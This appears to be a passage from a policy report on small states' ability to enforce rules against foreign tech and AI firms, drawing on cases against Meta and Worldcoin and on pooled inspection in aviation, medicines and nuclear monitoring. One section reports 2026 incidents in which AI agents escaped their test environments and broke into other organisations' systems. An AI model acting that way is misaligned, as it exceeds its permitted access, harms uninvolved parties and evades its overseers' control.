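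Companies can also threaten to leave. In August 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying publishers under a new law. The cost of carrying out such a threat depends heavily on the size of the market. Suppose that Meta makes a profit of $2 a year from each of Nigeria's 51 million WhatsApp users, or $102 million, and that a new rule would cost it $1 million a year in engineering work. The rule would take about 1 percent of its Nigerian profit. On the hypothetical island of 300,000 people, 200,000 users would bring in a profit of $400,000, so the same rule would cost two and a half times that profit.

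The Nigerian figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them, because engineering costs are much the same in both places while profit grows with the number of users. A small state therefore has the best chance with rules that cost a firm very little, or that the firm already follows somewhere else. For example, switching on a consent screen that already exists for Europeans might cost a few thousand dollars.

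A state's bargaining power also depends on its own alternatives. *Who Can Change Course?* uses "retained option value" for the practical alternatives a government still has after committing to a technology. A state can keep full legal authority over a service and still be unable to change supplier, because it would have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff. Its threat to block a company is not credible if its own clinics would stop working.

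### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Nigeria has tested these ideas more thoroughly than any other African country. It has more than 200 million people, and three of its agencies imposed penalties totaling nearly $290 million on Meta or its Nigerian subsidiary, according to Nairametrics (2025). The cases concern privacy and advertising, not AI models. But Meta uses algorithms to profile users and choose their advertisements, and a regulator would face the same obstacles in an AI case.

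The largest penalty came in July 2024, when the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million after a 38-month investigation with Nigeria's data protection commission. TRT World's *Nigeria slaps Meta with $220M fine over 'multiple' data violations* lists the accusations, which included sharing Nigerians' data without permission and abusing a dominant position. Meta appealed on 22 grounds. According to 21st Century Chronicle, it argued that the orders were vague and technically impossible to carry out in the time allowed. These are two of the causes that Chayes and Chayes identified, though a company that wants to avoid a fine has good reason to raise them.

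A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and sided with the commission on nearly every contested issue, according to the FCCPC (2025). It also awarded the commission $35,000 in investigation costs, Pulse Nigeria (2025) reports. Meta threatened in court filings to suspend its platforms in Nigeria, and the authorities insisted on payment by the end of June. Two months after the deadline, the services were still running and neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*. More than a year later, the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

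Expertise was not the main obstacle here, because the commission's investigators built a case that survived an appeal. Meta's threat to leave also looks like a bluff, since its services continued long after the deadline. The commission lacked a quick way to collect the fine, and the long delay allowed Meta to bargain over it even after losing its appeal.

The data protection commission had less success. In February 2025, after 17 months on a case covering more than 60 million people, it ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and change its practices. Meta sued, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing, and threatened to close its Nigerian operations. In October, on the day the court was due to rule, the two sides announced that they were settling. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Premium Times,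 compares the settlement with the original orders.

The commission had ordered Meta to get express consent before it used people's data for targeted advertising, to assess the effect of its algorithms on human rights and democracy, and to stop sending data abroad without approval. The settlement replaced these orders with Meta's promise to use "best endeavours" to improve its measures in line with the law. Meta paid the commission's lawyers but no fine, and admitted no wrongdoing. A data protection lawyer, Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, pointed out that the law already required most of what Meta promised. He saw no strong evidence that the company had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. The commission's spokesman defended the deal, saying that it aimed to correct breaches, not just collect fines, and that Meta had run awareness campaigns.

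The settlement may have been a surrender to a more powerful company, but the commission may also have expected to lose in court. Seven and a half months later, a different court annulled the third penalty, partly because another regulator had not given a fair hearing.

That regulator was the Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria, which had demanded 60 billion naira, about $37 million, from Facebook Nigeria over advertisements it had not approved in advance. TVC News' *Lagos Court Nullifies ARCON's N60Bn Fine On Facebook Nigeria* reports that the court nullified the fine for three reasons. The council had announced the violation and the penalty in the same notice, so the company had no chance to respond. The alleged breaches were crimes under the council's own law, and only a court could punish them. The council had also pursued a local subsidiary without proving that it owned or ran either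 platform.

More bargaining power would not have saved that case. The council needed legal expertise in its own statute more than it needed engineering expertise. The ruling on the subsidiary is also a warning for states that plan to enforce AI rules through a company's local office. Their laws have to make the local company explicitly responsible for its foreign parent, because a court may not assume that it is.

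A non-profit organisation and five individuals then brought a fourth case. In September 2026 a Lagos court found that Meta had violated their privacy by profiling them for advertising without a lawful basis. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity. The court awarded $100,000, which was 0.05 percent of the $200 million the applicants had requested. The case took 254 days, much less time than the regulators had needed, though Meta can still appeal.

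The court also gave Meta eight weeks to file an affidavit showing that its data processing in Nigeria complies with the law. That is a stronger demand than anything in the data commission's settlement, but the affidavit is still Meta's own statement. A regulator could check part of it cheaply by asking a hundred volunteers to refuse targeted advertising in their settings. If the volunteers cannot find the option, or still see advertisements based on their browsing, the affidavit is wrong. Officials could organise this in a few weeks without access to Meta's servers.

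By the autumn of 2026, a settlement and a court ruling had removed about $70 million of the roughly $290 million in penalties, and Meta was negotiating over the rest.

### Kenya, Brazil and Ireland

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, had equipment in Kenya that the authorities could seize. It scanned people's irises to prove that they were human and paid them in cryptocurrency. In May 2023 the data protection commissioner told it to stop collecting scans, but it continued. In August the interior ministry suspended its work, police seized equipment, and the scanning stopped. In May 2025 the High Court ruled in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, that the collection had been unlawful. It ordered the project to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision.

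The commissioner was right about the law from the beginning, but the company obeyed only when the state could physically stop it. A frontier developer that serves Kenyans over the internet has no equipment there for the police to seize. Supervising the deletion was harder than ordering it, because the commissioner had to confirm that no copy remained on servers abroad. That required technical skill and access to the company's systems, and Kenya could not insist on either once the scanners were gone.

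Brazil's data protection authority won concessions from Meta without a large penalty. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for each day Meta failed to comply. A full year of fines would have cost Meta little more than $3 million. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. At the end of August the authority lifted the ban after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object, and leave out data from users under 18 for the time being.

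Meta negotiated because it wanted to offer its AI products in one of its largest markets, and further defiance might have led to a longer ban. The fine was too small to explain the decision. Meta's withdrawal of its tools also put pressure on the authority, and the final agreement let the training go ahead with some protections. The authority needed little technical expertise to verify that the notices had appeared and the objection form worked, since anyone with an account could check. It would have needed much more to confirm that Meta had kept children's posts out of its training data.

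Ireland has about 5.4 million people, well below the Forum of Small States' limit of ten million. In August 2024 its Data Protection Commission, which had more than 200 staff, went to the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. Within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. X later made the commitment permanent, and the commission ended the case without a fine.

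Ireland's leverage came from EU law and from X's decision to put its European headquarters in Dublin. EU law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and Irish courts can give orders to companies present in the country. Most small states could hire more data protection staff, but they could not easily attract a global platform's regional headquarters. Ireland also depends on these companies for jobs and taxes, which gives its government a reason to be lenient.

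### Which requirement failed

| Case | Company's response | Result | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's consumer commission and Meta, $220 million | Appealed and threatened to leave | Tribunal upheld the fine, then settlement talks | Collecting the penalty |
| Nigeria's data commission and Meta, $32.8 million | Sued and threatened to leave | No fine, and general promises instead of orders | The penalty, and perhaps the commission's procedure |
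| Nigeria's advertising council and Facebook Nigeria, about $37 million | Sued | Court annulled the penalty | Legal authority |
| Six applicants and Meta in Lagos | Contested the case | $100,000 and an order to prove compliance | Size of the penalty, and checking compliance |
| Kenya and Worldcoin | Ignored the first order, then stopped when suspended | Court ordered deletion of the data | Access to check the deletion |
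| Brazil and Meta's AI training | Withdrew its AI tools, then accepted a plan | Notices and a simpler way to object | Checking what went into the training data |
| Ireland and X's chatbot | Agreed within days | X stopped using the posts | None obvious |

Italy's unpaid €20 million fine against Clearview AI is an example of weak leverage. Italy has a large, experienced regulator, but Clearview has little in the country that the regulator can reach.

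None of these regulators lost because its staff could not test an algorithm. On this evidence, bargaining power and sound legal procedure matter more than machine learning skills. But the cases are a biased sample, because regulators choose which ones to bring. These were mostly about consent and data handling, which an official can often judge from a privacy policy and a registration form. A regulator that cannot measure whether a credit-scoring system treats islanders unfairly will probably never open a case about it, so its lack of expertise will not show up as a defeat.

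Whether a state is held back more by a lack of expertise or of bargaining power probably depends on whom it is dealing with. A local lender needs the state's licence, so expertise is the scarcer resource. A small state lacks both when it deals with a frontier developer that has no office in the country, and more testers would not give it any leverage. Nigeria's dealings with Meta fall in between, because Meta wants to stay in the market and the authorities' weaknesses were in procedure and persistence. Training in administrative law might help such a regulator more than a course in testing models.

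Expertise and bargaining power also strengthen each other. If a regulator can specify exactly what a company should change, and show that the company already does it in Europe, the company can comply at little cost and would be embarrassed to refuse. A vague order is easier for the company's lawyers to challenge.

### A comparison that could settle the question

A better test would compare countries that acted against the same company for the same conduct. Worldcoin is a promising case, because regulators in Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and Indonesia also ordered it to stop or suspend its work. Researchers could record the size of each regulator, the number of people scanned in each country, whether the company had equipment or staff there, and how long it took to obey. The company's motives and technology would be much the same everywhere, so differences in its response would more likely come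 from differences between the states.

To cover more than one company, researchers would collect formal orders against foreign technology firms in as many countries as possible. They would sort the orders into four groups by whether the regulator had many specialists or few and whether the firm had a lot or a little to lose in the country. A year later, they would check whether the firm had paid and whether its product had changed. In small markets, well-staffed regulators should still get results if expertise is the main obstacle, but even the best-staffed should mostly fail if the main obstacle is bargaining power.

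If firms obey 30 percent of orders in one group and 60 percent in another, the researchers would need about 42 orders in each group, or 168 across all four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of confidence. Data protection authorities alone have probably issued that many. Small, poor states have issued very few, so that group would be the hardest to fill.

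The researchers would also have to look for cases that regulators never brought. They could ask each regulator which complaints it dropped and why. If the reason given is usually that nobody could test the system, the case for training is stronger than it would appear from fines alone. If it is usually that the company did not reply or that a minister intervened, training would not have helped.

Donors could add an experiment at little cost, since they would pay for the same training either way and the only extra work would be keeping records. If an agency plans to train 40 regulators over four years, it can draw lots to decide which 20 go first. Two years later it would compare how many cases each group had opened and how many companies had changed something, separately for local deployers and foreign developers. With only 20 regulators in each group, the comparison would detect only large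 effects.

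## What pooled checking has achieved in other fields

States have shared inspection work for decades in aviation, medicines, nuclear matters, tax and food trade. Pooled checking of AI has almost no track record, so these older arrangements are the best evidence on whether it can help a small state and what makes it fail.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, leaves the inspection of airlines to governments. Since 1999 it has audited the governments themselves, to find out whether each can oversee the pilots, aircraft and airports it is responsible for. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that from 2022 to 2024 auditors used a standard list of 790 questions on laws, staff, training, licensing, inspections and the handling of known problems. A state's score is

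satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a public web page, lets anyone compare several states' scores with the global average. Questions about aircraft design do not count against an island state that builds no aircraft.

A small state gets an outside examination that it could hardly organise alone, a list of specific faults, and the same test as larger countries. Some small states do well. Fiji, which has fewer than a million people, scored 76.25 percent, against a global average of 70 percent and an Asia-Pacific average of 66.6 percent, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026).

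The average score of the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. States improved most in areas that depend on paperwork or training. The score for qualified technical staff rose from 48.5 to 63.2 percent, while the score for resolving known safety problems rose only from 55.1 to 57.1 percent. Aviation authorities have had about 25 years to close this gap between rules and practice, and the AI indices show a similar one.

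ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. It takes the overall gain of about five points as a sign that its audits help. That is plausible, but progress is not secure when 44 percent of repeat scores fall. Individual states can improve quickly when they correct the faults that audits find. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent after ICAO checked its corrections in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

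It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number is far lower, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits.

ICAO's audit programme is well established, but its coverage is thin. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and other activities in three years, or about one every six years for each of its 193 members. It had never audited six states, three of which are small islands (Dominica, Kiribati and Tuvalu). According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the agency is considering whether old audit results should expire, and a new study group will look at how the programme could give small states more practical support.

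### Shared aviation authorities

A small state can also delegate part of its aviation oversight to a regional body. ICAO still holds the state responsible, and expects it to keep enough staff to deal with the regional body and understand its reports.

Six Eastern Caribbean states with roughly 600,000 people share one civil aviation authority, whose record shows both the benefit and the danger of pooling. In an older comparison, ICAO found that Eastern Caribbean states lacked 41 percent of what an effective oversight system needs, a respectable result for such small states given the global average of 42 percent. However, they lacked 63 percent of what was needed for the qualification and training of technical staff.

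The penalty for failure came from a single large state, the United States, whose Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation authorities. Airlines from a country in its lower category may keep their existing American routes but may not open new ones, as HSToday explains. The Eastern Caribbean held the top rating in 2006, when Searchlight (2006) reported that the American ambassador was enthusiastic about the business it would bring. In 2019 American reviewers gave the shared authority fourteen recommendations, according to the *Communiqué* (2020) of the OECS, the regional organisation to which the six states belong. In May 2020 the Americans lowered the rating for all six at once, AeroSafety World (2020) reported.

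Technical weakness does not seem to have been the main obstacle to recovery. Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024) traced the downgrade to laws that left the authority too exposed to direct political influence. A month later, ICAO published findings that put the authority above the regional average in airworthiness, personnel licensing and flight operations, according to the authority's own press release, carried by St Vincent Times. Charles Fernandez, Antigua and Barbuda's aviation minister, told a budget debate that the country was still pursuing the top rating, Antigua News Room reported.

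Six governments that share an inspector also share its legal defects, so a delay in amending the law can harm all of them. Members of a regional AI laboratory would face the same risk if foreign regulators came to rely on its results, so the members would need to guarantee its independence in law before it opened.

Pooled checking has fewer demonstrated results in the Pacific. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office supplies expertise to island governments, and its members include Kiribati and Tuvalu, the two Pacific states that ICAO has never audited. ICAO piloted its assessment of regional bodies on the office before the pandemic, and a full assessment in 2027 was proposed at the office's annual meeting in May 2026. The assessment is voluntary, and the regional body pays for it. Until it happens, there is no current outside score to show whether pooling has improved oversight there.

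### Medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) checks products as well as regulators. In its prequalification programme, assessors examine a manufacturer's evidence for a medicine, vaccine or diagnostic test, and inspectors visit the factory. WHO then lists the products that pass. UN agencies and large donors use the list when they buy for poorer countries, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate. An external evaluation published by WHO (2019) estimated this market at about $3.5 billion.

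A prequalified product still needs approval in each country. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes how WHO shortens that step:

1. The manufacturer submits the same technical file to the national regulator that WHO approved, and authorises WHO to share its reports.
2. WHO gives named officials at the regulator access to its assessment, inspection and test results on a secure website.
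3. The regulator checks the product against those reports and decides within 90 days. It can still refuse.

Even a regulator with two pharmacists can therefore read a large team's full reasoning, and its staff learn from good assessments. A second version of the procedure uses reports from trusted national regulators, such as Switzerland's or Australia's. By the end of 2025, the two versions and their equivalents for diagnostics and mosquito control had produced 1,712 national registrations, including 198 that year, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

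Before the procedure began in 2013, the median registration in Sub-Saharan Africa took one to two years. The 2019 evaluation found that 59 of the 123 registrations in 2017 took no more than 90 days and 41 took more than 120, so the median was slightly above three months. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median of 90 days, compared with a conservative estimate of two years for ordinary registration.

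These comparisons probably make the procedure look better than it is, because manufacturers choose which products to submit and in which countries. Comparing approval times within a single country is fairer. In 2023, Sierra Leone took an average of 150 days to approve an ordinary generic medicine after a full review and 30 days to approve a prequalified one by verification, according to *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries*. In Ghana, verifying a prequalified generic took longer than a full review of an ordinary one, at 118 days compared with 56. Shared reports save work only if the regulator has the staff and the will to act on them quickly. The 2019 evaluation found one country that had decided all 15 of its applications within 90 days and another that had decided none within 120.

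The version based on trusted regulators has not become faster either. Roldão Santos (2026), in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, gives median times of 110, 76, 131, 121 and 111 working days for 2021 to 2025. These include time spent waiting for companies, and the products are newer than the generics on the other route. Regulators can go much faster when they prepare in advance. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug for preventing HIV, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe did so in 18.

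The evaluation also estimated that prequalification saved between $826 million and $1,074 million a year by letting more manufacturers compete for donors' orders, which lowered prices. The programme cost $28.4 million, so each dollar spent saved roughly $30 to $40. The evaluators extrapolated much of this from a few leading products and acknowledged that other health bodies contributed. Even if only a tenth of the savings came from prequalification, they would be three or four times what the programme cost.

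### A Caribbean regulator with one full-time officer

*Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues, 2020) compared medicines regulators in 35 countries of the Americas. Regulatory capacity was lower in countries with smaller populations and lower total economic output, but had no clear link with income per person. Many of the countries with the weakest regulators were upper-middle-income or high-income.

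Preston and colleagues advise small states to do less and focus on approving products by relying on trusted regulators, licensing importers, and collecting reports of harm. They say most can do without a national testing laboratory, which is expensive to run and can't establish the quality of a whole product line from one sample. A small state could divide AI work in much the same way and leave laboratory testing to a larger partner.

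The Caribbean Community follows this advice through a joint office in Trinidad and Tobago. The office checks that a medicine is the one a trusted regulator approved, reviews the main documents and recommends the product to 15 member states. It served 17 million people with one full-time officer and one or two part-time officers. The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the office had recommended 353 products since 2017, more than 40 a year, and had shared 742 safety reports with its members.

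The office was also fragile. *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) found that the median approval time rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018. The full-time officer had left in December 2017, and a replacement started the following March. The vacancy explains only part of the delay, because the office was also receiving more products that WHO had not prequalified, which took longer to check. Extavour worked for the office, but the finding is unfavorable to it.

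Its recommendations are not binding, and each government has 60 days to accept or reject one. Liberti and colleagues had no figures on how many governments approved the products.

### Nuclear tests and nuclear material

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. A central office processes the recordings and sends the raw data and its analysis to every member that wants them.

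The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization supplies its members with evidence but leaves governments to judge whether an explosion was nuclear. A small state can set up a national data centre with a few trained people and free software, and reach its own view of a suspicious event. Members share the cost on a scale based on the UN's, so a state that pays the UN minimum of 0.001 percent would contribute about $1,300 to a budget of about $130 million a year. The organisation's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

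The network has succeeded in large part because a nuclear test shakes the ground whether or not the government responsible cooperates. It is weaker on enforcement. The organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, and North Korea kept testing after its earlier tests were detected.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. In the 1970s it introduced the small quantities protocol, which spares states with very little of this material from paperwork and inspections that would serve little purpose. About a hundred states, many of them small or poor, have such a protocol.

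The original version suspended too much. A state did not have to report what material it held at the start, the agency generally could not inspect it, and the state did not have to declare a new nuclear facility until about six months before material arrived there. The agency therefore had no good way to check that a state still qualified for the exemption. In 2005 its governing board called this a weakness and restored the initial report, the right to inspect and early notice of new facilities. A state's existing agreement changed only if it accepted the new text. Saudi Arabia kept the old version for years while it built a research reactor, and gave it up in 2024.

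Lighter duties are reasonable for a state with little to inspect, as long as inspectors keep the power to check that it has little. The same would apply to an AI rule that exempted small developers or states with few data centres.

### Tax audits

Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which the OECD and the UN Development Programme launched in 2015, pools experienced auditors. A developing country's tax office asks for help with real cases, usually audits of multinational companies that may have shifted profits abroad. An auditor, often from another government's tax office, then works beside the local staff. The local office keeps the legal power, signs the tax demand and defends it in court.

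The programme reports that this work had brought in more than $2 billion in extra tax by the mid-2020s and returned over $100 for each dollar of operating costs. There is no comparison group, so the total may include tax that local auditors would have collected anyway, and a few very large cases could account for most of it. But even if nine-tenths of the money would have come in without help, the programme would still have raised $10 for every dollar it spent.

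This method would suit checking AI systems used locally, because a bank supervisor can give a visiting expert access to a lender's records under its existing powers. These checks would be harder to fund than tax audits, which can pay for themselves. A check that stops a lender from unfairly rejecting islanders saves the government little money, however much it helps the islanders.

### Food exports

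Five international bodies, including the World Trade Organization, WHO and the World Bank, set up the Standards and Trade Development Facility in 2002. It gives fairly small grants and help preparing projects to countries whose farmers and food companies struggle to meet importers' rules on pests, toxins and chemical residues. A grant might train plant inspectors or help exporters trace a pest to the farm it came from. The facility does not certify food or decide what an importing country must accept.

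It has supported more than 200 projects and preparation grants. Its record is harder to sum up than the tax programme's because each project covers a different product and market. Exports also rise and fall with harvests and prices, so a good year after a grant is weak evidence that the grant worked. A better measure is the change in the share of shipments that border officials reject before and after a project, preferably compared with a similar product that received no help.

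The facility shows how a pooled fund can help exporters meet requirements set by others. A similar fund for AI would help a software company in Senegal meet European requirements, but it would do much less for a Senegalese regulator who wanted to know whether an imported chatbot was safe.

### Conditions for success

The most successful of these arrangements have a test that stays useful for years, consequences for those who fail or refuse it, steady funding, and results that every member can use. Few have all four. The test-ban network, for example, imposes no consequences on anyone, and WHO shares its full reports in confidence instead of publishing them. All of these arrangements survived, so they may make pooling look easier than it is.

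| Condition | Strongest example | AI systems in local use | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable test | WHO's checks of a fixed product | Possible, if the regulator repeats the test after updates | Weak, because new models quickly solve old tests |
| A loss of market access | The American aviation rating and donors' medicine purchases | Strong for licensed firms and public suppliers | Weak, unless large markets take part |
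| Steady funding | Members' fixed shares for the test-ban network | Affordable from members' fees | Mostly national budgets, which governments can cut |
| Data open to members | Test-ban recordings | Possible, if contracts and privacy law allow it | Depends on what developers agree to release |

AI most obviously lacks a market penalty for products that fail. Donors made prequalification valuable by tying $3.5 billion of purchases to it. The twelve islands that might jointly buy chatbots would spend $1.44 million a year, or 0.04 percent of that sum. A development bank could create a larger incentive by paying only for AI systems that have passed a shared test, as the health donors do for medicines.

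A successful programme can still lose funding. Rethink Priorities estimates that manufacturers' fees cover only about 30 percent of the cost of prequalification. The WHO department that runs it lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after cuts in foreign aid, although the programme had an estimated return of at least $30 for every dollar spent. An AI laboratory that depended on one donor would be more vulnerable to cuts, because it would have no such savings to show.

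### Models that change within months

The strongest reason to doubt that these precedents apply to AI is that they depend on a product that stays the same and a maker who lets inspectors in. Preston and colleagues explain that a regulator relying on a trusted approval has to confirm that the medicine has the same ingredient and comes from the same production line at the same factory. For diagnostic tests, *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* lists the version, design, component suppliers and instructions for use among the things that must match.

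A developer can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight without changing its name. If regulators took 111 working days (about five months) to approve it, the median for the trusted-regulator route in 2025, the developer might replace the model in that time. Drug companies also have an incentive to let inspectors into their factories, because they want the sales that follow. Frontier developers have refused access to testers from Britain and the EU, and twelve islands acting together would have less influence than either.

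Supporters of pooling can reply that medicines and aircraft change too, and that regulators have learned to check the changes. Under the trusted-regulator route, a national authority has 30 working days to decide on a change to an approved medicine. WHO reports pilots in which several authorities relied on one review of a change. Most approvals came within six months, compared with several years under the usual procedures.

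AI changes should be quicker to check, because a computer can rerun a test in hours. If an agent test costs $25,000 a run, as estimated earlier, twelve states could test four new models a year for about $8,300 per state.

They could also borrow an idea from the test-ban network and monitor models without the maker's permission. Suppose each of the twelve puts its 300 local questions to the same public chatbot every week. At 2,000 tokens a question and $5 per million tokens, the total bill for a year would be under $2,000. If 85 percent of the 3,600 answers are acceptable, the margin of error for one week is

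1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 3,600) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 points, and for the difference between two weeks it is about 1.7. A fall of three points would therefore stand out, and the twelve could ask the developer what had changed. An AI judge could do the weekly scoring. Its mistakes would matter less here than in a single test, because a judge that errs in the same way every week can still detect a change. Native speakers would then read the answers that had become worse.

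This reply works well for chatbots, hospital tools and other systems already in use. It is much weaker for the dangerous abilities of frontier models, because even a well-funded pooled body would need the developer's consent to test a closed model without its safeguards.

### The closest parallels

Medicines are the closest match for AI systems in local use. Both are mostly imported, and the same product goes to many countries, so one thorough assessment can serve them all. In both cases the importing state has power over a local buyer, importer or clinic even when the maker is far away. Local use also matters for both, because a drug that passed its trials can cause unexpected reactions in a new population, and a scoring system can fail on people who were missing from its training data. The Caribbean office suggests that pooled checking of AI systems could give a small state useful recommendations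 at low cost, so long as more than one person can do the work and each government acts on the results. The main difference is that an AI system needs retesting after updates, while a tablet from the same production line should not change.

Frontier models have more in common with nuclear material. A few organisations in a few states hold the most dangerous capabilities, the harm could cross borders, and inspectors need access to sites and secrets that governments guard closely. A small state benefits from the International Atomic Energy Agency without sending its own inspectors, because it can read the agency's conclusions about its neighbours. But models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal in containers, because a developer can copy a model's parameters to another computer in minutes.

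Nuclear inspection also falls mainly on weaker states. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires full inspection of members without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to examine companies in the United States and China, the two strongest powers in the field. The treaty banning chemical weapons is a more encouraging precedent because its inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries under rules that apply to every member. Both countries ratified it in 1997, after years of negotiation.

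## What unequal capacity does to global AI rules

Any large scheme for checking AI would need money from rich states. If the capacity gap harms only people in states without testers, that money is aid, and AI testing has to compete with vaccines and schools for it. If the gap also harms people in the United States, China and Europe, rich states would be protecting themselves by paying, and their security ministries, which have much larger budgets than aid agencies, might contribute.

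People who think the gap harms everyone point to four effects. Untested systems may become concentrated where nobody checks them. Standards may serve people badly when most states have no part in writing them. Governments may distrust agreements if members cannot check one another's compliance. States may also split into blocs that have different rules and do not accept each other's tests.

### Regulatory havens

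A regulatory haven is a place that a company chooses because its rules, or the officials who apply them, are weak. Suppose a company has a risky diagnostic tool that would need a year of checks in Europe. It could first sell the tool in a country with no testers, collect money and patient data there, and then return to Europe with a record of use that nobody had examined. Patients in the first country would be exposed to the tool's early mistakes, and Europe would receive misleading evidence.

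The closest documented cases only partly fit the pattern of companies seeking out states that are unable to check them. One happened inside a rich country. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no testing permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and American accident investigators later named the state's insufficient oversight of such tests as a contributing factor. Arizona had chosen light rules to attract companies, so the case shows that a company will move to avoid a check but gives little evidence about whether companies look for states that can't carry one out.

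Worldcoin, the iris-scanning project that ignored Kenya's first order to stop, also operated in Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong, so weak enforcement doesn't explain its choice of countries. Low incomes may explain more, because they make a small cryptocurrency payment attractive to more people.

Surveys of companies' intentions are even weaker evidence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 16 percent of AI start-ups said they were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad because of the EU's AI Act. The figure combines two different decisions, the start-ups had an interest in a softer law, and the EU did not finish the Act until 2024.

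This evidence doesn't settle whether AI companies seek out small or poor states because those states cannot test AI systems. Few cases are known, but countries without inspectors have no record of what inspectors would have found.

Frontier AI developers seem unlikely to move to small states with weak enforcement, mainly because the chips, engineers and investors they need are mostly in the United States and China. Such havens are more plausible for firms that collect data, sell finished products or run an open-weight model on rented computers. A fraud group using an open-weight model could reach victims in any country from a haven, although it could also hide quite well in a large state.

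### Incidents that began in a well-staffed country

The 2026 incidents suggest that harm can spread even without a regulatory haven. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents had left their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. All three companies are American, and the United States had the largest safety allocation in the comparison of government budgets.

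In each case, the damage was to organisations that had no part in the test. Hugging Face is an American company, so that break-in does not prove that an agent caused harm across a border. But an agent that can reach outside computers over the internet can reach one in Barbados as easily as one in the United States.

A small state's lack of staff could then harm others. Suppose a faulty agent enters the computers of a hospital, a port and a ministry in three states where the chance that anyone notices and reports the intrusion is 10 percent. The chance of at least one report is

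1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

If the chance of a report in each state were 80 percent, at least one report would be almost certain (0.99). The developer would learn of the fault after three victims instead of perhaps thirty, and some of the later victims could be in large states. The 10 percent figure is an assumption, but it is plausible because only about one low-income country in four has an incident response team with recognised international links.

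So the incidents support sharing the cost of detection more clearly than they support the idea of havens. They also raise the question of whether governments should pay at all, since the agents belonged to companies.

### Standards that most states inherit

The best-known measure of unequal influence comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. It compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members (61 percent), mainly in the Global South, were parties to none.

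Some of the exclusion results from the advisory body's choice of initiatives. Its sample included the G7, which has only seven member countries, so at most seven countries could have belonged to every initiative. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which almost every state took part. The count therefore exaggerates the 118 countries' absence from AI diplomacy in general, but it fairly measures their absence from the meetings where rich countries drafted the principles that later laws borrow.

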